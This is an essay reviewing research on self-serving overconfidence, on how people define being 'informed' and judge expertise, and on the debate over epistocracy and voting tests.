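Suppose a columnist gets angry letters about an article and wonders whether the article was any good. Her readers may be fair, in which case 30% of good articles and 80% of bad ones bring angry letters. Or they may hate being proved wrong, in which case 60% of good articles and 20% of bad ones do. At first she thinks these two explanations are equally likely, and that the article is as likely to be good as bad.

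If she takes both explanations into account, she should be 47% sure after reading the letters that the article was good. But she may prefer to settle on whichever explanation fits best. Readers would send angry letters 55% of the time if they were fair and 40% of the time if they were resentful, so she should conclude that they were fair, which would leave her only 27% sure. If her pride makes resentment look like a slightly better explanation than it is, she may switch to it and become 75% sure. This small bias would raise her confidence by 48 points, but it would raise it only a little if she averaged the explanations.

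Qiao tested this with coloured balls. Participants saw a ball and estimated how likely it was to have come from one urn rather than another, when either of two accounts of the urns' contents could be true. In one part, they earned the same whichever urn the ball came from. In the other, they earned more if it came from Urn X, which gave them a reason to hope for X without changing the evidence.

More than 60% of participants averaged the two accounts, and about 17% chose the better-fitting one. The prospect of more money raised belief in Urn X by 0.5 percentage points among those who averaged, by 8.4 points among those who chose the better-fitting account, and by 1.7 points across all participants. People with more extreme opinions about the economy were also more likely to choose the better-fitting account.

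The participants hoped for money and their pride was not involved, so the experiment shows who is susceptible to a preference, not that vanity is a common preference. Its result is somewhat at odds with Thaler's null result because extra money is ordinary good news, although it is at least good news for oneself. The explanation for the difference between the groups is also unconfirmed. If people switch accounts, the effect should be largest when the two accounts fit almost equally well. Qiao's estimates pointed that way but were too imprecise to confirm it.

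Tetlock's hedgehogs also relied on a single explanation, but they kept it whatever happened, while Qiao's participants chose whichever explanation fitted the latest ball.

### Status and persuasion

A person can gain from seeming informed even if she doesn't care about her self-image. In 2012 Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported six studies of whether overconfidence helps people win status. Overconfident members of a group tended to gain more respect from the others, partly because they behaved in ways that made them look competent. The researchers also found that people with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident, and that strengthening that desire made people more overconfident.

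Only the last of these findings is direct evidence of a motive. People can benefit from a habit without having adopted it for that benefit, and a person who was always sure of herself may rise in a group without having wanted to. People who want status may also exaggerate their answers to impress the researchers.

In an experiment published in 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tried to separate what people believe about themselves from what they show others. After all the participants had taken a test, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had been among the best. Before the conversations, all the participants privately estimated how well they had done and were paid for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade others were more overconfident, though they had taken the same test and knew no more about their results.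 Zimmermann describes this as causal evidence that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively.

Because the estimates were private, mere boasting is an unlikely explanation. A more innocent one is that people who are about to make a case for themselves think of points in their favour, and those are the points they remember when asked for an honest estimate. The wish to persuade is still a motive, but they needn't want to admire themselves.

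According to Buser and colleagues, the same research found no tendency to favour good news once feedback arrived, but people's confidence had risen before they got any. In the Danish experiment, too, caring about a task affected people's first estimate more clearly than it affected how they weighed good news against bad. If a motive mainly affects beliefs before feedback, or memory long after it, experiments that measure only the immediate reaction will often miss it.

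Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi later studied debating competitions, where the organisers decide at random which side each team defends. Debaters moved towards believing the side they had to argue for. But they had also just spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for that side, which could persuade even an impartial person. Commentators aren't assigned a side at random, but they spend much of their working lives making a case to an audience. Either a motive to believe their own case or the time spent thinking of arguments for it could leave them surer of their opinions than the evidence warrants.

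### Experts who learn that they were wrong

Someone whose work depends on being an expert has more to lose from a mistake than a beginner. Jerry Kim and Sanghoon Hoonie Kang tested whether this makes experts react badly to criticism. *Expertise as a Liability*, Rutgers' announcement of their research, describes six studies. In some, baseball fans and people who didn't follow the game predicted what would happen after a pitch, and experienced investors and students judged how much money start-ups would attract.

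At first, the experts made overly precise judgements 16.3% of the time and the novices 22.4%. After the researchers told people they had been wrong, the experts' rate rose to 27.1% and the novices' fell to 13.2%.

An expert could reasonably dismiss a single failure as bad luck, but that would leave her precision unchanged. She might, however, learn more from each result than a novice does and feel better informed even after a result that went against her.

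Kim and Kang also tested a remedy, and its effect counts against this innocent explanation. Some people first wrote a short paragraph about values that mattered to them and times when they had lived up to them. Psychologists call this self-affirmation, and the idea is that people feel less threatened by criticism when they have just been reminded of their good qualities. Experts who did this became less overconfident after negative feedback and learned from it. Writing about their values didn't change what they knew about baseball, so if it changed how they took bad news, their knowledge can't be the whole reason they took it badly. The exercise may still have worked by putting them in a calmer or more careful mood. The university also says that the researchers had primed people to think of themselves as experts, so the results may reflect feeling like an expert as much as being one.

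Kim and Kang looked for the same reaction outside the laboratory, in umpires' calls from 408 major-league baseball games and in the survey of American finance chiefs. When the stock market had done worse than the finance chiefs had projected, the chance that their next forecast would be too precise rose by 26%. This is hard to square with the earlier report that finance chiefs learned somewhat from experience, though they could learn slowly over the years and still react this way after a bad quarter. A board may also press its finance chief for a firm number after an unpleasant surprise. Kang believes that many scientists responded to criticism during the pandemic by holding to their views more firmly, but none of the six studies that Rutgers describes tested that.

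### Economists with a side to defend

Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident*, used a public survey that regularly asks 51 economists at seven elite American universities for their policy opinions and how confident they are in them. The researchers called economists ideological if their answers consistently favoured either free markets or government intervention.

The economists were generally less confident about questions on which their profession disagreed, as one would hope. But the more ideological ones were more certain than their colleagues about questions that divide supporters of free markets from supporters of intervention, though sometimes they were certain of opposite answers. On other questions they were no more certain than anyone else. If they were simply confident people, or hedgehogs, they should have been more certain about those questions too.

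A motive would make people more certain only where they have a side to defend. Kozlowski and Van Gunten explain this pattern differently. They think ideology makes hard questions look simple. An economist who judges a minimum wage by its effects on employment, poverty and prices will often find that some effects favor the policy and others count against it, and will feel torn. An economist who asks only whether the policy interferes with the market gets a quick, clear answer, and can be certain of it without wanting it to be true.

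The survey also can't show that anyone was overconfident in the sense of being wrong too often, because many of its questions have no agreed answer. The researchers compared confidence with consensus in the profession, but an economist who knows more than his colleagues about a disputed question should be more confident than they are. Some of the ideological economists may have formed consistent views about markets because they had studied them closely. Others may have been addressing the policymakers and journalists who read the results and would not find "uncertain" a very useful answer.

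## How people choose the standard for being informed

The experiments on motive mostly measured everyone by the same standard, such as a test score. But people who call themselves informed choose their own standard, and they probably know what they are good at before they choose it. The newspaper reader and the econometrician, for example, have different ideas of what being informed means.

The table shows how many people could truthfully say they stand out if being informed had several parts, skill at one part were unrelated to skill at another, and everyone judged themselves by their best part.

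| Number of parts | In the top half on at least one | In the top tenth on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% |

People who know a lot about one part of politics tend to know more about the others too, so the true figures would be lower. Still, a large share of the public could honestly make such a claim. The limits that follow from Benoît and Dubra's argument don't rule this out, because they apply only when everyone uses the same ranking.

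Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average. They write that this "cannot possibly be true", but admit in a footnote that it could be if professors define good work differently, for example by teaching or by research. They say the harm comes when people use their own definitions to judge others. Anyone who says that only a few people hold informed opinions is judging others by his own definition of "informed", and the people he dismisses could have different definitions under which he is uninformed.

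### Vague traits and clear ones

In 1989 David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg reported that people rate themselves above average mainly on traits that leave room for interpretation. They found no clear bias on traits such as punctuality, where most people agree about what counts. People also rated themselves less highly when the researchers gave them a fixed definition. In 1992 Dunning and Geoffrey Cohen found that people define abilities by their own strengths and judge others by those definitions. In related research, ambitious and persistent people thought those traits make a good leader, while friendly people thought friendliness does.

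"Informed" is about as vague as "good leader", and most people would like to be informed and could work at it. *Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect*, with 1,573 American participants, confirms that people attribute desirable traits to themselves more than to others, and somewhat more so when they can control the trait, though control mattered much less than in the original study.

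Making a definition clearer doesn't always make people more modest. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* reports a replication of Kruger's 1999 study. The replication's 756 American participants rated themselves above average at easy skills and below average at hard ones. Some participants received an easy interpretation of each skill, and others received a difficult one. Both groups found the skills less ambiguous than people who received no interpretation did, but the easy version raised people's view of their standing and the difficult version lowered it. So a clear standard that is easy to meet can lead people to rank themselves too high, even if they have no motive to do so.

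### When self-esteem is at stake

People may also define success by their own qualities because of where they have lived. Dunning and colleagues give the example of Boston and rural drivers, who face different conditions and learn different ideas of good driving. To test whether wanting to feel good about oneself also plays a part, they ran three small experiments with Cornell students.

In one study, 32 students read about a successful therapist and rated how much each of her characteristics, such as good grades or being the youngest child, had helped her. Half expected to play a therapist in front of others a few minutes later, and the rest expected to watch. Those who expected to play a therapist rated the characteristics they shared with her as more important than the ones they didn't, by about half a standard deviation. The observers showed no such preference.

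In another study, 24 students took an easy or a very hard version of a test that supposedly measured a fixed intellectual ability. They then rated which characteristics had helped a stranger stay married for 25 years. Students who had failed the test favoured characteristics they shared with the stranger, while students who had done well hardly did. The test had nothing to do with marriage, so failing it can't have taught them anything about what makes marriages last.

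For their third experiment, Dunning and colleagues collected 20 students' self-descriptions a week or two before giving them a test, so that the result could change the students' ideas of success but not their earlier self-descriptions. Students who then failed the test rated people who resembled them higher on qualities such as leadership and creativity than people who didn't. Those who did well showed no such pattern.

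This is the kind of evidence needed to show a motive, because the researchers randomly chose whose pride to threaten. But the difference between the groups only narrowly reached statistical significance in one experiment, and barely reached it in the other two. If the true effects were as large as the measured ones, all three experiments would have reached significance only about one time in seven. The real effect is probably smaller than these results suggest.

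Definitions also depend on which examples come to mind. In *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, people who called themselves dominant emphasised the attractive side of dominance, and people who didn't emphasised the unattractive side. But drawing people's attention to good or bad examples of dominant behaviour also changed how dominant they said they were. A columnist who spends his days with other columnists may think being informed means being good at what columnists do, simply because he sees so many examples of it.

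### Changing the criteria to fit the candidate

A person can also change the standard depending on whom he is judging. He might demand a doctorate from a critic who lacks one, then demand practical experience from a critic who has a doctorate.

In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported something similar in hiring. People who evaluated a man and a woman for a traditionally male job, such as police chief, changed their view of whether the job called for toughness or communication skills in a way that favoured the man, though they didn't misjudge what either candidate was like. Those who changed their view this way also thought of themselves as more objective.

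Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, retested the finding with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science*, and it did not hold up. They found no overall shift in criteria, and male evaluators slightly preferred the female candidate. People who thought themselves highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women. Of 194 scientists who had tried to predict the results, 184 expected the men to favour the male candidate.

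Tierney and colleagues suspect that many participants guessed the study's purpose and didn't want to look sexist. Men lost their preference for the woman when the researchers had first threatened their self-image, which hints that pride has some influence. The researchers call their explanation of this result highly speculative.

In 2011 Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Lee Ross studied future parents whose plans conflicted with their beliefs. They thought home care was better for children but planned to use day care. These parents read about two studies with different methods and opposite conclusions, and they preferred the method of whichever study found day care to be just as good. They had apparently chosen a standard of evidence to suit their hopes. But in a much larger version of the experiment by Charles Ebersole, parents with the same conflict preferred the method that supported what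 they already believed, even though they hoped it was wrong.

People can hold a convenient standard for being informed without wishful thinking. A political scientist, for example, may find the kind of evidence that supports her views more convincing simply because she thinks it leads to the right answers.

Ebersole also asked some participants which method was better before they learned what each study had found. That removed the effect of their beliefs on how they judged the studies. People who want to know whether they chose their own standard honestly could likewise write down what being informed about a subject requires before they find out who meets the requirements.

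### Who counts as an expert

Many people who consider themselves informed don't claim to be experts. They say they listen to experts and that other people don't, but they still have to decide who the experts are.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked a large, nationally representative sample of US adults whether a scientist was an expert. The scientist they described had a doctorate from one major university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. People were much more likely to call him an expert when his position suited their cultural values, such as individualism. UPI (2010) quotes Kahan as saying that the problem isn't "that one side 'believes' science and another side 'distrusts' it".

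Both sides can therefore believe that science supports them. Suppose 80 out of 100 scientists consider a risk serious and 20 don't. If a man who agrees with the 20 dismisses three-quarters of the other scientists, he will count 20 experts on each side and can sincerely report that the experts are divided.

Some of this could be sound reasoning. Suppose a man is 90% sure that a risk is not serious. He thinks an author with good credentials has a 70% chance of being a real expert. He also thinks real experts are right 80% of the time and everyone else is right half the time. By the rules of probability, he should be 78% sure that such an author is a real expert if the author agrees with him, but only 55% sure if the author disagrees. The same problem arises with the woman who trusts a test less after a bad result.

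However, hearing from the author who disagrees should also make him less sure of his own view, lowering his confidence from 90% to about 79%. Someone who only wants to protect his outlook would dismiss the author and stay 90% sure. Asking people whether a scientist is an expert can't distinguish these two reactions, because both involve trusting the scientist less.

Researchers also disagree about how far the effect goes. Van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that Kahan's theory predicts that telling the public about a scientific consensus will push people further apart, and that this prediction has largely failed. Van der Linden was answering Kahan's criticism of his research, so he isn't a neutral judge. But if he is right, people may be selective about which individual scientists they count as experts and still give some weight to what most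 scientists think.

### Seeing bias in other people

Being informed can also mean being able to look at the facts without bias. Nearly everyone rates themselves above others by that standard because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described it in 2002. They gave people short accounts of common biases and asked how much they showed each one and how much others did, such as the average American or fellow travellers at an airport. People thought they were less biased than the others. Later studies found that forensic experts also saw bias as a problem mainly in their colleagues.

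In 2012, Richard West and colleagues found that people who scored higher on several measures of ability and thinking style had slightly larger blind spots, meaning a stronger tendency to think themselves less biased than others. When the researchers tested people for those biases, performance was generally unrelated to either ability or the size of the blind spot. A 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues did not find larger blind spots in people of higher ability. Both teams relied on people to report their own college entrance test scores.

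Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested ability directly in two experiments with 1,057 Americans and Canadians. In the first, on a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their own bias at 4.20 on average and the average respondent's at 4.73. If everyone judged accurately, the two figures would be about equal. In both experiments, the correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was 0.20. If ability and blind spot size both follow a bell curve, the abler of two random people would have the larger blind spot only about 56% of the time.

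The cause of even this small link is unclear. In the first experiment, more able people gave themselves lower bias ratings, but their ratings of others were similar to everyone else's. In the second, their self-ratings were similar to everyone else's, but they gave others higher bias ratings. A single cause, such as clever people's pride in their own objectivity, should have produced the same pattern both times.

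Abler people were in fact less prone to three of the six biases in the second experiment:

- judging a decision by how it turned out
- accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable
- letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate

People who thought they were much less prone than others to a particular bias generally weren't. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality improves a person's whole impression of someone. Abler people have some reason to think they are less biased, but they don't seem to know which biases they are less prone to.

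Mandel and colleagues favour an explanation based on the questions themselves. Researchers tell people that a bias is common and then ask about the average person, so people reasonably answer that the average person has it, but they aren't told that they have it themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of people rated others above the middle of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves there. People's ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of others, as this explanation predicts.

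Neither result is strong evidence for this explanation. Self-ratings should vary more anyway, because people differ in how biased they are, while everyone rated the same average respondent. And if people think others are more biased than themselves, whatever the reason, more of their ratings of others will be above the middle. To test the explanation properly, researchers could leave out the statement that most people show the bias and see whether the blind spot shrinks.

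The psychologist Keith Stanovich, one of West's co-authors, thinks politics is a special case. In a passage quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's *Myside Bias*, he writes that intelligent people are used to seeing themselves as less biased than others, and that for most biases they are right. But he says they are just as prone to reasoning in favour of their own political side, and their good record elsewhere makes this hard for them to notice. He suspects there is "a particularly intense bias blind spot among certain cognitive elites". The experiments by Mandel and colleagues didn't test this, because none of the biases they measured was about people's own political beliefs. Their results do support the premise that more able people avoid some other biases.

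### Tests that academics write

Researchers who test whether people are informed have to choose a standard too. In *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down*, a 2021 essay in the magazine Quillette, Stanovich argues that "cognitive elites" choose one that suits them. He says they "load the tests with things they know and that privilege their own views", then treat the good results of people like themselves as proof that their views are sound.

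His clearest example is a questionnaire that asks people whether they trust universities or scientific research and marks them down if they don't. If a man complains that the test is unfair because people like him had no part in writing it, his complaint is in effect treated as more evidence that he is uninformed.

The choice of factual questions also matters. Suppose liberals and conservatives know the same amount overall. On facts that liberals like, 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives answer correctly, and on facts that conservatives like, the percentages are reversed. If eight out of ten questions are about facts that liberals like, liberals will score 72% on average and conservatives 48%. With the opposite mix, the scores will swap.

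Stanovich cites a survey in which more than half of "very liberal" Americans thought the police kill at least 1,000 unarmed black men a year. He puts the true number below 100 and says researchers on misinformation seldom ask about such errors. He also describes how Conway and colleagues rewrote a questionnaire on authoritarianism, replacing praise for "the ways of our forefathers" with praise for "progressive thinking". Conservatives had scored higher on the old version, but liberals scored higher on the new one.

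He includes his own work in the criticism. In the 1990s he and his colleagues wrote a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, with several questions about whether people would revise their beliefs in response to evidence. In 2018 he and Maggie Toplak found that people's willingness to revise a belief depends on which belief it is. The questions had been biased against religious people and conservatives, and he says this made some correlations wrong by a factor of two. He has also removed a section on anti-scientific attitudes from his test of rational thinking, because people learn at university which answers to give. These admissions are more persuasive than his complaints about other researchers, since he had reason to defend his own tests.

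Unfair tests don't show that anyone wrote them in order to look good. Stanovich calls the urge to choose questions that embarrass one's opponents irresistible, but he also blames research teams in which everyone thinks alike. A team without religious members could write a question that is unfair to religious people without noticing.

A critic could say that Stanovich, too, has chosen his examples to suit his side. In his essay he calls academics "my tribe", but he also writes of the "woke successor ideology", and nearly all his examples are of tests that are unfair to conservatives or mistakes that liberals make.

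### Questions with right answers

Some questions have a right answer no matter who wrote the question. Human activity is warming the climate, and someone who denies it is wrong even if the question makes his party look bad. Stanovich accepts this on other subjects, since his example about police killings works only if there is a true number of killings.

Stanovich's better argument is that a wrong answer doesn't always show ignorance. He cites research by Kahan in which removing questions on climate change and evolution from a test of scientific knowledge made it a better measure of what people know about science. A woman may know what biologists say about evolution and still answer "false" because of her religion. Her answer is wrong, but it is poor evidence that she is ignorant of biology in general. Light and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing opponents of the scientific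 consensus on uncontroversial facts, so Stanovich's criticism doesn't explain away the opponents' low scores.

It also matters whether a test predicts anything beyond its own scores. Mandel and colleagues found that people who scored well on reasoning puzzles with no political content were less prone to several biases. They also cite earlier studies linking open-minded thinking to more accurate judgements. They measured open-mindedness with a short questionnaire whose statements name no particular belief, such as that people should disregard evidence against their established beliefs. In their second experiment, though, open-minded people were less prone to only one of the six biases. Academics may favour standards they do well by, but some of those standards do identify people who reason better.

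Stanovich makes an exception for intelligence tests, which he calls among the least biased tests in psychology. Academics do well on those too, so even on his view, a test isn't discredited just because the people who wrote it score highly. But we can't use a test of reasoning to decide how much reasoning should count towards being informed, compared with, say, having lived on a low income when the debate is about welfare. That choice would matter much more if governments used such a test to decide who could vote.

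Stanovich recommends that researchers who disagree design their tests together and agree in advance what each result would mean. Like Ebersole's participants, they then have to commit to a standard before they know whom it will favour. The two camps that disagreed over whether overconfidence is a trait eventually ran a study together.

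## Whether a motive behind the framing counts against it

Even if a man's idea of an informed person comes partly from his wish to be one, he might still be right about who is informed. Whether his wish counts against him depends on what he is claiming and how much of his case rests on his own judgement.

### What defenders of the framing claim

Brennan's case for epistocracy is an argument about power. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he describes three juries. The first convicts without paying attention to the trial, the second convicts because of wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant for being Muslim. He says it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even one that happened to be correct. He concludes that nobody should lose life, liberty or property by force because of a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people.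 Governments make decisions that can take these away by force, and in a democracy voters choose the government. So, he argues, citizens have a right to competent voters, just as defendants have a right to competent jurors.

Brennan argues that restricting the vote would be less unjust than letting everyone vote, though not fully just. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, lists several ways to give competent people more power. Voters could have to pass an exam, or competent people could get extra votes. A council of people who had passed a test could veto laws but not make them. Or those who passed could vote on behalf of people of similar age, race, gender and education who had failed. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), Brennan compares voting with plumbing and hairdressing, which people need a licence to do. He also acknowledges that some demographic groups would have more power,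 because advantaged people know more about politics.

Elite common sense is advice to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. It gives nobody any power. The coalition should consist of people who show signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept, such as intellectual achievement or success in a competitive field. Personal admiration is a worse guide, because the people who impress us tend to share our blind spots. One advocate suggests starting with the top tenth of people who had an Ivy League-level education, although he didn't have one himself, at least as an undergraduate.

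An essay in The Free Press defends "elitism over the elites", meaning high standards of inquiry rather than deference to credentials. Such standards are harder to object to, but people can easily believe they meet them, since most people think they are less biased than others.

### The argument from motive

The case against people who use the framing has four steps:

1. The people who define the informed group include themselves in it.
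2. Their wish for standing partly explains why they define it as they do.
3. If a wish explains why someone holds a belief, the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.
4. So their definition deserves no weight without independent evidence.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. The conclusion is milder than it may sound, because it allows that the definition could be correct.

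The first premise is often true, but it has exceptions, such as the plumber who defers to epidemiologists and the advocate who didn't have the education he recommends. The size of the group also matters. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, notes that Brennan suggests limiting a voting exam to basic facts and largely uncontested social science, and that an easier exam would let more people qualify. If 70% of adults passed, nobody would gain much standing by passing. Anyone who agrees with Brennan's remark that "most people know nothing" has more standing to gain.

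The second premise is harder to establish about a particular person. Experiments show that a motive can shape people's views of themselves, but the results are averages over hundreds of people. Brennan may enjoy the thought that people like him should have more say, but the jury argument could also persuade someone who expected to fail the exam. Public Seminar's *Against Jason Brennan's Book* (2017) argues that there are no "innocent" ideas, since ideas have sources and articulate interests. If so, that also applies to the idea that everyone should have an equal vote, so it is no reason to doubt Brennan's idea more than that one.

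### How much a biased source is worth

The third premise is too strong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that economists understand trade policy much better than other people do. An economist then tells her that they do. How much she should change her mind depends on how likely he would have been to say so if it were false:

| Speaker | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Her belief afterwards |
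|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake in the answer | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Would like it to be true | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Would say it whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Only the last speaker's word provides no evidence. According to the second premise, a wish *partly* explains the definition, which puts most people who use the framing in the middle row, so their word is weak evidence.

In each of these cases, the reader ends up at least as confident as she was at the start. Treating a suspect origin as proof that a belief is false is the genetic fallacy. But if she had thought the economist was neutral and raised her confidence to 90%, learning about his motive should lower it to 60%. So a motive can be a good reason to be less confident in a claim without being a reason to think the claim is false.

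Friedman (2021), in *Political Epistemology, Technocracy, and Political Anthropology*, makes a similar point about lobbyists. He says the information they give politicians is very likely to be biased, but a person's bias "may coincide with the truth". He thinks that critics who dismiss lobbyists as biased are really relying on their confidence that the lobbyists are wrong about an issue such as global warming.

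A motive matters less when there is direct evidence for the claim. Suppose a surgeon badly wants to be the best in her hospital. If 2% of her patients have complications, compared with 5% of her colleagues' patients, and the patients are similar, her vanity is irrelevant. It would matter again if she had chosen which operations to count or left out a bad month. People with a motive can offer sound evidence and still omit other evidence, so their critics should look for omissions.

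However, no complication rate can settle what "informed" should mean. The man who reads four newspapers and the econometrician can each argue for their own standard, but neither can prove it right by experiment. The argument from motive has more force here because the case for each standard depends more on the judgement of the person defending it. A partial check is to ask people who would fail a standard whether they accept it. Many people who can't read a regression table would agree that someone who evaluates job-training schemes ought to be able to, and they gain no standing by saying so. This is roughly what advocates of elite common sense mean when they ask for signs of trustworthiness that outsiders could accept.

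### Who is in a position to see the motive

Mitchell and Tetlock give five grounds for doubting that psychologists and commentators can see the hidden motives behind other people's opinions.

Mitchell and Tetlock first argue that disputes about the causes of a judgement rarely have a clear winner. One psychologist can say that people are fooling themselves, another that they are trying to impress others, and a third that they have made an honest mistake. Every flattering account of why people hold their political views also has an unflattering alternative. Mitchell and Tetlock conclude that psychologists who choose between such accounts must be relying on something besides their expertise.

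Psychologists often distrust what people say about their own reasons, but this supports the psychologists' explanations only if their indirect methods are more accurate. Researchers have found it very hard to design methods that clearly separate conscious causes from unconscious ones.

Psychologists also sometimes say that people act against their own interests, when the psychologists themselves have decided what those interests are. Mitchell and Tetlock imagine a voter from a racial minority who wants race to play no part in how people are treated, and so votes for a Republican who opposes affirmative action. To call that vote irrational, a psychologist would have to know what is good for the voter better than the voter does.

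The fourth ground is that psychologists sometimes treat disputed facts as settled. Some call people defensive for rejecting their results on the Implicit Association Test, which infers bias from how quickly people sort words and pictures. But researchers who study implicit bias disagree about what the test measures.

Finally, Mitchell and Tetlock don't trust psychologists to catch each other's mistakes. A paper in a leading journal may have needed approval from only an editor and two reviewers, and many social psychologists share values that could lead them all to miss the same errors. The field's failed replications show that it can correct itself, but slowly.

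The complaint about interests has little to do with whether people overrate their knowledge, since a test score doesn't depend on anyone's view of what is good for them. The difficulty of choosing between explanations is more relevant. Experiments such as Thaler's, in which people receive messages that should teach them nothing, deal with this difficulty better than Mitchell and Tetlock's general pessimism suggests. But they can't show whether a particular columnist's self-assessment is motivated, which is what critics of the framing usually want to establish.

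Mitchell and Tetlock mean epistemic parity only as a starting stance. Suppose a woman says she knows more than most people about public affairs, and we start out 50% sure that she does. She then scores in the top tenth on a test. If people who know more do that 40% of the time, and people who only think they know more do it 5% of the time, we should now be 89% sure that she knows more. She may also say it because she likes to think so. Both explanations can be true, and treating them as rivals can make proof of vanity look like proof of ignorance.

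In a 2022 filing in a Supreme Court case about a Colorado anti-discrimination law, a group of scholars suggested that researchers' personal interests had influenced studies of the stigma that gay, lesbian and bisexual people face. The American Psychological Association and two other organisations replied that such attacks don't meet the standards of science, which call for judging research by its concepts, methods and interpretation. Mitchell and Tetlock answer that this view of ad hominem arguments helps to protect psychologists' authority. It does, but any successful defence of a profession would do the same, even a correct one. The association's rule works well when outsiders can inspect the data and repeat the study, but less well when a psychologist says that someone is "in denial", because readers then have to rely on the psychologist's judgement.

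### Who decides who is informed

In *Against epistocracy* (2017), John Quiggin asks who gets to decide who is well informed, and then who decides that. In a follow-up, *Expertise and punditry* (2017), he calls this a fatal flaw in any plan for rule by an informed elite. The problem would exist even if nobody were vain, but vanity makes it worse because whoever chooses the test can choose one they would pass.

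Kogelmann cites a 2017 paper by the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman for the sceptical view that non-experts can't identify experts. Kling's *Jeffrey Friedman on expertise in public policy* quotes an abstract in which Friedman argues that any supposed expert may be wrong, that experts disagree, and that other people can't reliably tell which of them is right or when a consensus is mistaken. He concludes that if anyone has expertise on complex political problems, "we are unlikely to know who has it".

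That may be too sceptical. A commenter on Kling's blog asked how anyone could confidently lend money to a company if, on this view, lenders can't tell whether its managers are any good. A commenter on Quiggin's follow-up pointed out that medicine and physics have the same problem and manage to overcome it. Quiggin offers part of an answer. Newspaper pundits used to predict elections from their feel for the public, until statisticians using polls did a much better job. That works for elections because the votes are eventually counted, whereas nobody can see what would have happened to the economy without a tax cut.

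Quiggin also criticizes Brennan personally for writing that most experts thought the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement, was good for the global economy. Quiggin says opinion among Australian economists ranged from lukewarm support to strong opposition. He calls Brennan "clearly not well-informed" on the issue and says an ad hominem argument is appropriate here. Australian economists are a small part of the profession, so Brennan may still have been right about most experts. But the ad hominem argument isn't a fallacy if the question is whether to take Brennan's word for what experts think. It concerns his knowledge and not his motives, and Quiggin gives evidence for it. It doesn't affect the jury argument, which would be just as good or bad if someone else had written it. The criticism also fits poorly with Quiggin's claim of a fatal flaw, because in making it he decides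 for himself who is well informed about a trade deal.

Even a perfect way of finding informed people wouldn't show that they should have more power. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing more to deserving power the "expert/boss fallacy". In a reply that Econlib (2011) calls clever, Brennan agrees that knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but says he is only taking power away from people who would use it incompetently. But if ten people share a decision and five lose their votes, each of the other five has twice as much say as before, whatever the reason. Offsetting Behaviour's *The Case Against Democracy* (2016), a blog post quoting a review of Brennan's book, adds that Estlund worries about fairness, while Brennan thinks the public's welfare matters more than hurt feelings. *Authority and Expertise* also argues that people can reject rule by experts without denying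 that experts exist. Someone could therefore agree that few people are informed about politics and still want everyone to have one vote.

### How defenders would find the informed

Brennan suggests testing people with questions from a long-running US election survey, the American citizenship exam, or school-level exams in economics and political science. Kogelmann thinks epistocracy can't work, but he agrees that it is easy to test people's knowledge of current events and social science. His objection is that competent voters must also be motivated to do what is right, and no exam can detect that. Anyone asked whether they always try to act justly will say yes. Giving to charity isn't a reliable sign either, because some people do it to pay less tax and others can't afford to. This is a serious problem for epistocracy but a smaller one for the framing, which is only about who is informed.

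Ingham and Wiens argue that an exam could select for harmful traits along with knowledge. Suppose voters are deciding on a property tax, and the right choice is to raise it. Knowing more makes people 10 points more likely to choose correctly, and owning a lot of property makes them 25 points less likely to. People with neither characteristic choose correctly 55% of the time. If 80% of those who pass the exam own a lot of property, and 30% of those who fail do, then:

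- those who pass choose correctly 45% of the time (55 + 10 − 0.8 × 25)
- those who fail choose correctly 47.5% of the time (55 − 0.3 × 25)

The informed voters do worse here even though being informed helps everyone. Their claim to be informed would be true, but it would be a poor reason to let them decide.

Gibbons describes two kinds of epistocracy that depend less on an exam. One is a lottery, in which a random sample of citizens takes part in a programme to make them competent and then votes. People can't select themselves in a fair lottery, though somebody still has to design the programme. The other gives power only to institutions with a solid record of outperforming more democratic ones.

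Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, would give specialised bodies such as the World Health Organization authority within their own fields. She argues that this avoids disputes about who is a political expert, because fields such as medicine and climate science already have standards for judging expertise. She also says that non-experts don't widely disagree about who the scientific experts are. That claim is hard to reconcile with the findings of Kahan and colleagues, whose participants were more likely to call a scientist an expert when his position suited their values.

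Gibbons admits that it would be very difficult to protect such institutions from people who wanted to abuse them. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, suspects that we lack the knowledge to make epistocracy work well. Until Congress intervened in 1965, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and said the tests measured competence. Brennan is right, as a matter of logic, that excluding people for bad reasons in the past doesn't show that there are no good ones, but the tests are still a bad precedent.

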